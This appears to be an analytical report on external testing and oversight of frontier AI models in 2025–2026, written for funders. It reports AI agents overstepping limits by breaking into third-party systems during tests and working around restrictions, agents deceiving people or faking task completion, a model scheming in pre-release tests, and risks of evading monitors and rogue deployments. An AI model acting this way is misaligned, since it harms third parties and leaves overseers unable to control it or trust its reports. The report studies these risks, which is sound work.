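The institutes mainly gained practice and a route to early access. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. But the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover other frontier developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

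### Two findings that led to changes in 2025

In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the product's protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). Without CAISI, the flaws would probably have remained until another researcher or a criminal found them. But flaws that engineers can fix in a day are about the easiest findings to act on, and they are far less serious than a catastrophe.

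Under a longer arrangement, the British institute attacked the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 every week from May 2025, with access to tools that OpenAI doesn't offer the public. Testers who work alongside the developers in this way can prompt many small repairs, while those who arrive in the last week before release can do little except ask for a delay.

Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published that advice in the model's system card in May 2025, when it released a later version with further training. This is a rare case of an outside tester advising against deployment and the company not releasing that version. Anthropic's own staff had also found serious problems in early snapshots, so the company might well have made the same decision alone.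 Apollo's advice was easy to follow because it came while the model was still in training, so Anthropic could train it further and didn't have to cancel a launch.

### GPT-5.5 and a repair that outsiders couldn't confirm

In April 2026, the British institute found a weakness in the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 during testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. The institute could not test that version properly, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

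The check probably did some good, because OpenAI worked on a weakness that it might otherwise have left in the released model. But Transformer argued that taking a company's word for such a repair might have been acceptable in 2023 and no longer was. The institute's repeated success in jailbreaking GPT-5.6, the next release, gave some support to that view.

### Fable 5, withdrawn days after release

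The most drastic action against a frontier model so far came after its release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected institutions first, so they could prepare for models with its hacking abilities. In June it released Claude Fable 5, the first public Mythos-class model, with added safeguards against misuse.

On 12 June, days after that release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the company received no specific details of the security concern but understood that the government believed someone had found a jailbreak. Bloomberg's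 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented.

According to LBC, Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially halt all new releases. The objection is reasonable if the standard was that no jailbreak may exist, because expert testers nearly always find one eventually, so hardly any model would pass.

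Anthropic then trained a new filter that in more than 99% of cases blocked the technique described in an Amazon report. On 30 June it announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", the Free Press Journal reported.

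If CAISI really held that view of the old safeguards, the shutdown looks like an overreaction. Without the order, Anthropic would probably have trained a similar filter once it learned of the technique, and customers would have kept their access in the meantime. But the government couldn't have known at the start how far the technique reached, and the shutdown ended the exposure at once. The case shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market within days. It is poor evidence that testing led to a good decision, because outsiders couldn't compare the finding with a published standard.

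### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this, The Information reported. Two days later, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch at the government's request. It had shared details of the partners with the government, according to Reuters.

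OpenAI's own tests placed the main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Sol found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but didn't produce a working one. Fortune (2026) reported that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards before launch. Altman told staff that staged release at the government's request was "not our preferred long-term model", according to Tom's Hardware.

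The White House cleared the launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI set the release for 9 July, 13 days after it announced the delay.

Without the request, OpenAI would probably have released the model to the public in late June. The delay gave testers more time and let the partners use the model before potential attackers could. It is less clear that the government's review made the model itself safer. The British institute is the only tester whose findings can be linked to specific repairs. It reported universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to fix. Without the institute, OpenAI might have launched the model with those weaknesses.

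METR's assessment of Sol led to no visible delay, restriction or new safeguard. METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the full text of the model's reasoning. It couldn't measure a reliable time horizon, but it concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. If that conclusion was right, the release didn't need to change. For that release, the assessment could have reduced risk only if METR had reached a different conclusion and OpenAI had acted on it. METR's findings about cheating were still useful to other testers, which is an indirect benefit.

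### GPT-6 Astra, over the threshold and released

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a developer changing its plans because of its own tests. The main steps took four weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability |
| 7 August | Told the public |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra under new security requirements |
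| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra, starting with a limited set of organisations |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the first conclusion to internal evaluations and expert assessments from the preceding days. OpenAI's own specialists then ran Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The specialists supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas, and Astra built working attacks on both. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections.

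The Critical threshold triggered stronger safeguards but did not prevent Astra's release. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more cyber requests and added monitoring that can stop a customer's task if the model seems to be acting without permission. It also held back the most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for approved defenders. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT subscribers would get the model "in the coming days", so the first organisations had only a short head start.

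Two smaller models provide a rough comparison. On 22 September OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rated High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical, and gave them the same safeguards as GPT-5.6. If OpenAI had not tested Astra, or had rated it lower, it would probably have given Astra similar safeguards and might have released it some weeks earlier. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI was also reacting to a security incident during an earlier test, and that incident alone would have led to some of the new controls.

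Outside testers had less visible influence. OpenAI published the British institute's results on simulated attacks and Apollo's warning that its three-day test was weak evidence about Astra's alignment, but still released the model. It pointed out that Astra followed restrictions better than the previous model, which the public was already using. That is a fair argument for replacing the previous model, but a weaker one for Astra being safe, because Astra could also do far more damage.

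OpenAI also relied on monitoring as a safeguard while reporting that Astra had become harder to monitor. The British institute warned that Astra's ability to do more without writing down its reasoning could help it evade monitors, but the institute ran out of time to test this with the model working as an agent. OpenAI says the model's alignment is the main protection and monitoring is a second layer. It says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card doesn't give the limit, so outsiders can't tell when a future model crosses it.

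The developer itself therefore ran and funded the check with the clearest effect on Astra. Outside testers could still matter in such a case, for example if a company was about to rate a model too low. But the public record doesn't show an outside tester persuading a company to move a model above a threshold.

### The terms outsiders accept

Outside testers often work under confidentiality agreements. In a note on the GPT-5.6 assessment, METR said it had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential information and trade secrets, and METR said the review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on public information.

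But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still considers the evaluation an excellent step forward. It also defends such agreements, because they let companies share technical details they would otherwise keep private.

A right to block reports can mislead readers even if companies rarely use it. Suppose outside testers examine 100 models and find serious problems in 20, and developers block half of the alarming reports. Readers then see 90 reports, 10 of them alarming, so the rate of serious problems appears to be 11% when it is actually 20%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has blocked METR's reports in this way, but readers would see much the same thing if a company had.

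Testers could reduce this problem by announcing each assessment before it starts, as medical researchers do when they register trials. If a report never appeared, people would at least know to ask about it. A donor could require these announcements as a condition of a grant, but some companies might then refuse access because an announcement would reveal that a new model exists.

The public also learns of many outside findings through the developer. For Astra, the results from Apollo, the British institute, SecureBio and the security firm Irregular all appeared in OpenAI's system card. To its credit, OpenAI included unflattering results and the testers' statements of their limits. It could also revise the document afterwards, and six days after the release it added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

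Some outside reviewers get no access before release or less than a week, while others get more than 20 business days. In three days, a team can run tests it has already built and read a sample of the transcripts, but it can't do much to follow up on a surprising result. OpenAI released Astra while the British institute was still running follow-up experiments on the simulated attacks.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, wrote a standard called AEF-1 to agree on better terms for outside assessments. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. A small nonprofit can more easily refuse bad terms when it can point to a rule its peers also follow, but the standard can't require companies to allow outside assessments.

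The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers' safety practices in its AI Safety Index and published a new edition in summer 2026. The index puts pressure on companies through their reputations. A company can release a model whatever its grade, so the index matters only to the extent that customers, employees and lawmakers care about it.

### Harm caused by testing

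Tests can themselves cause damage. To see a model's full abilities, testers switch off its safeguards, give it tools and set it hard problems. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, AI agents working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym broke into a third party's real systems. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this. If so, the model was more dangerous to other people during the test than it would have been in public use.

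After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer. This accident during a test caused a longer interruption than most test results have.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

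Cyber tests also produce dangerous knowledge. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, which makes users safer once the flaws are fixed. Until then, anyone who stole the test records would have a working method of attack. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern that government testing gathers details of models and threats in federal computer systems, which attackers may target.

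The F term in the formula for a grant's value covers false reassurance, but a fuller version would also subtract the expected harm from the test itself. That harm is close to zero for a set of written biology questions. It may not be for an unrestricted model with internet access, so a donor who pays for such tests should expect to pay for isolation and live monitoring as well.

### Executive Order 14409

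President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the government acted against Fable 5. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".

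Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days also meets the terms. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to help defenders and operators of critical infrastructure prepare.

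A high score makes a model a covered model, which leads to an offer of early access, but the developer can still release it on schedule. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. It also covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify because it could guide an amateur through building a biological weapon or because it deceived its developers.

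The government's power to stop a release has come from other sources. It delayed GPT-5.6 with a request and stopped Fable 5 with an export control directive, which is not public, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argued that the administration was creating the licensing regime that its order had ruled out. That somewhat overstates the case, because a licensing regime has an application process and known criteria. But a company that has seen a rival lose its main product for 19 days has good reason to agree to a voluntary review.

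The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the administration planned to discuss it with industry at a meeting the next day. As of 10 September, the administration had still not published the framework, according to CBS News.

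The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy is justified, because a published hacking test would show developers what to train for and attackers what the government worries about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order instead for having the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so that no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't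 depend on AI companies for money. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Voluntary participation leaves gaps too. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reports that in late June Meta had not yet signed up for government review, although OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss risks if the criteria for which models it covers are too narrow or the review is too short.

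### State and European laws

Developers can't opt out of the laws in California, New York and the European Union in the same way. The table compares them with the executive order.

| Rule | Outside testing before release | If a model does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, up to 30 days, cyber only | The order has no penalty and no power to stop the release |
| California's SB 53 | Not compulsory, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | The release can go ahead, and the state can fine a developer that breaks its own published rules |
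| New York's RAISE Act | Not compulsory, though the state plans tests of its own | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Usually required of companies that sign the code | A signatory must hold the model back until the risk is acceptable, and regulators can restrict or recall it |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

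In California, a large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

The law makes a company's voluntary commitments enforceable, which gives test results more force than before. It also gives companies a reason to commit to less, because a court can much more easily find that a developer broke a promise to pause at a precise threshold than a promise to "consider appropriate measures". Karnofsky described similar pressure inside Anthropic when a finding would have required a pause.

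New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. After amendments it resembles California's law, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In November 2026 the state announced that its research centre would test AI models itself rather than rely on the companies' word (Shanklin, 2026, *New York Will Independently Test AI Models*). State testers could discover that a company's published claims are false, which would matter because the law depends on those claims, but testing would not give them the power to block releases.

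Congress could weaken both state laws. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would instead require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, which include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show they meet the Act's requirements by other means. Signatories must assess a model before putting it on the European market and send the EU's AI Office a report. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model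 is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

Under the code, a signatory that finds an unacceptable risk must not release the model until it has reduced that risk. The company writes the criteria for what is acceptable, so it keeps much of the discretion it has under its own policy, but a regulator can challenge its judgement. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, that is up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

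The Commission does not approve models in advance, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the Commission acts. To order a recall, it would need evidence that could survive a court challenge, and a test that merely fails to rule out a danger may not provide that.

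## Assessments inside AI companies before and between releases

Most of these rules and most of the checks described so far apply when a developer is about to offer a model to the public. By then the company's own staff may have worked with the model for weeks or months, and its files have been on the company's servers since training.

### How a model can do harm before its release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR compares powerful AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which need strong security long before anyone uses them. It contrasts these with cars and toys, where testing for crash safety or choking hazards before sale is early enough because the products mainly endanger the people who buy them.

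METR worries that thieves could copy a model's files, or that an employee could misuse the model for ideological reasons. The model could also pursue goals nobody gave it while working as an agent inside the company, and might sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers or persuade people to help it. A check in the last week before release can't prevent any of this from happening in the months before.

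In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents caused harm before release by breaking out of a hacking test and into another company's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, such as on whether the company monitors every internal use and what staff do when they see something alarming. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to work inside AI companies itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

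Defenders of release checks can reply that a release is the last moment before wide misuse and the hardest step to reverse. The point about misuse is strong. If one person in a million would use a model to attempt mass murder, a company with 5,000 staff has about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, while a product with 100 million users has about 100 of them. METR accepts this point and calls testing before release "likely a necessary measure", because it can prevent cybercrime and the spread of weapons knowledge.

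The claim about reversibility holds for models whose files anyone can download, since developers cannot recall them. It is weaker for models that stay on the company's servers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer within days of its release, although it could not take back answers the model had already given. METR thinks training is much harder to reverse than either release or internal use, because the files can still be stolen after everyone stops using the model. A developer could delete the files, but they are so expensive that it would do so only if it were very worried.

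METR wants companies to test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely inside the company, if not earlier. It also wants companies to forecast what their next models will be able to do, secure model files better, disclose more about unreleased models and give whistleblowers stronger protection. OpenAI did some of this in 2026 when it required GPT-6 Astra to pass a behaviour evaluation before staff could use it.

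### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR began a trial of a check that covers a company over a period of time instead of a model at its launch. It described the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full text of the models' reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

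METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' means with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed versions of this task that would take a person weeks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents did best where progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, which are the skills most needed for a hidden operation.

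To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from system cards, its own tests and private reports by the companies. It rated each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user wanted and how hard it tried to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent did something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of model behaviour and staged demonstrations of misconduct, although developers rely heavily on such tests before a release.

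On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could be fooled.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

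"Plausibly" is the right word, because nobody had found a rogue deployment. The evidence on motive seems the weakest part of the case. An agent that cuts corners to finish a job might start extra copies of itself and leave them running, which would count as a small rogue deployment. But METR had not seen an agent in real use with a motive to keep one going for its own purposes. The evidence on means is firmer and more reassuring, since it came from direct tests of the companies' best models. No release check could have supported a conclusion about all of a company's internal agents.

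### What the companies could withhold

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. But they could redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company initially took part.

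METR was unusually frank about how needing good relations with the companies affected its work. It objected only to redactions it considered fairly serious. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a regulator reading the report can't tell which company most needs attention. A reader commented under the summary that the evaluator depends more on the relationship than the company does on the evaluation.

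The findings also went out of date quickly. METR published them about two months after its assessment ended. If time horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since mid-March, in line with METR's later estimate, they were about five times as long by early December. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Until it does, its reassuring conclusion about large rogue deployments applies to models that the companies have since replaced.

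### How fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

METR next examined a single company in more depth. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports on its models and practices, and in May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about automated research. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

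From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to measure the effect themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The METR team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

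METR compared Anthropic's recent rate of progress with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
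| The index with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At the low end of the third row, Anthropic has hardly sped up. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast.

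The overall estimate covers only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) omitted this limit when it summarised the finding as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

Outsiders can examine the benchmark figures but not most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted this evidence. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same. METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,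 so another expert who saw it might have reached a different estimate.

Access to private documents made a clear difference in METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both versions are consistent with the same numbers, but a reader of the public one would have been much more confident that the factor was below two.

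METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

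The timing suggests that METR had some influence, but Anthropic may have been moving towards the same decision anyway. Still, among publicly documented releases, this is the closest case to an outsider persuading a company to accept that it had crossed a threshold.

### Assessors with desks inside the companies

By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators longer-lasting access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

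The companies then had to decide what these evaluators could publish. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets.

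Anthropic announced its arrangement two days later. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but it can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

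OpenAI announced narrower arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
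| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its priorities within agreed limits |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |

All four study parts of development that a release check barely covers. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting oversight and whether any model has tried to do so during internal use. It will have access to selected snapshots and training data, and can question the researchers involved.

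Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff involved, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. The agreement lets Transluce's staff study at least one model that only OpenAI employees can use, but they may not publish results about such models. The public will therefore learn nothing from this project about the models that pose the risk METR described in 2025. However, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

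Apollo accepted a different restriction, under which it can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted safety researchers who thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but agreed that it had not kept the pledge. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, and relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire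 for more than $5 billion.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke and too many personal ties to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably not be allowed to audit it.

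METR has now publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice about automated research, which makes it hard to believe that friendship has silenced it. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. A bank supervisor can impose penalties and the bank can't make it leave, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time and METR can respond only by telling the public.

Access is also useful only to evaluators who know what to do with it, and two teams with the same access could reach very different findings. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well.

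### AVERI's four levels of assurance

An "independent assessment" can mean three days with a model or eleven weeks inside a company, and readers need a way to tell these apart. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, has proposed one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, argues that auditors should examine AI companies as well as their models. The auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against private evidence and judge its practices against published standards, much as financial auditors do with accounts.

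AVERI's proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. An AAL-1 audit covers particular systems for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. This is about the best that outside testers could usually do when AVERI wrote the proposal. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, assess the organisation as a whole and take less on trust. AAL-3 requires deeper access and still less trust. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors, which would make it suitable for a treaty between rival states. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

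By these descriptions, Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra reached AAL-1 at most. METR's work at Anthropic was probably closer to AAL-2, because its staff could compare the company's public statements with internal data. None of the autumn arrangements comes near AAL-4, because a company that chooses which documents, staff and models outsiders see could mislead them.

The levels would help most if companies had to meet a minimum level. For example, an insurer could refuse to cover a company without an AAL-2 audit, or a law could require one. Until then, a company can choose a low level or none at all. A high level gives outsiders good reason to believe what the auditors report, but it doesn't make the company safe, since the auditors may report that its safeguards are poor.

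### Which dangers each approach can catch

The two kinds of check overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests.

| Danger | Check just before release | Assessment of the company |
|---|---|---|
| An amateur gets weapons help from the public model | Tests for it directly | Mostly misses it |
| Criminals get past the public model's filters | Tests for it directly | Mostly misses it |
| Thieves copy the model's files | Usually too late | Can examine security |
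| An employee misuses an unreleased model | Too late | Can examine who has access and who is watching |
| Agents work against the company during internal use | Finds warning signs at best | Can examine incidents and safeguards |
| AI speeds up research faster than people can check it | Measures some of the skills involved | Can measure the actual speed |

An assessment covers only what it was designed to study. METR's Frontier Risk Report was about rogue deployments, for example, so a donor who worries mainly about theft would have to fund a security review by people with different skills.

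Periodic assessments can also miss a model entirely. Suppose outside assessors spend one month in every six inside a company, and each new model is used internally for two months before its release. On average, the assessors would miss half of the models during internal use. A release check would cover every model that reaches the public, but only at the end of those two months. Permanent assessors would be there for every model's internal use, at about six times the staff cost of the month-long visits.

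Whether a funder should favour release checks or assessments of companies depends first on how they think a catastrophe would happen. If 40% of the harm from a dangerous model would come before its release, even a perfect release check followed by a perfect response could prevent at most 60% of it. A funder who worries mostly about amateurs with biological weapons can reasonably assume that almost none of the harm would come before release and pay for release checks, but one who worries mostly about loss of control should assume a much larger share and favour assessments of companies.

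Company assessments also look more neglected than misuse testing. Developers and government institutes already pay for a good deal of misuse testing before releases, and commercial customers want the filters to work. METR and Transluce decline payment for their work inside companies, so donors have to cover most of its cost.

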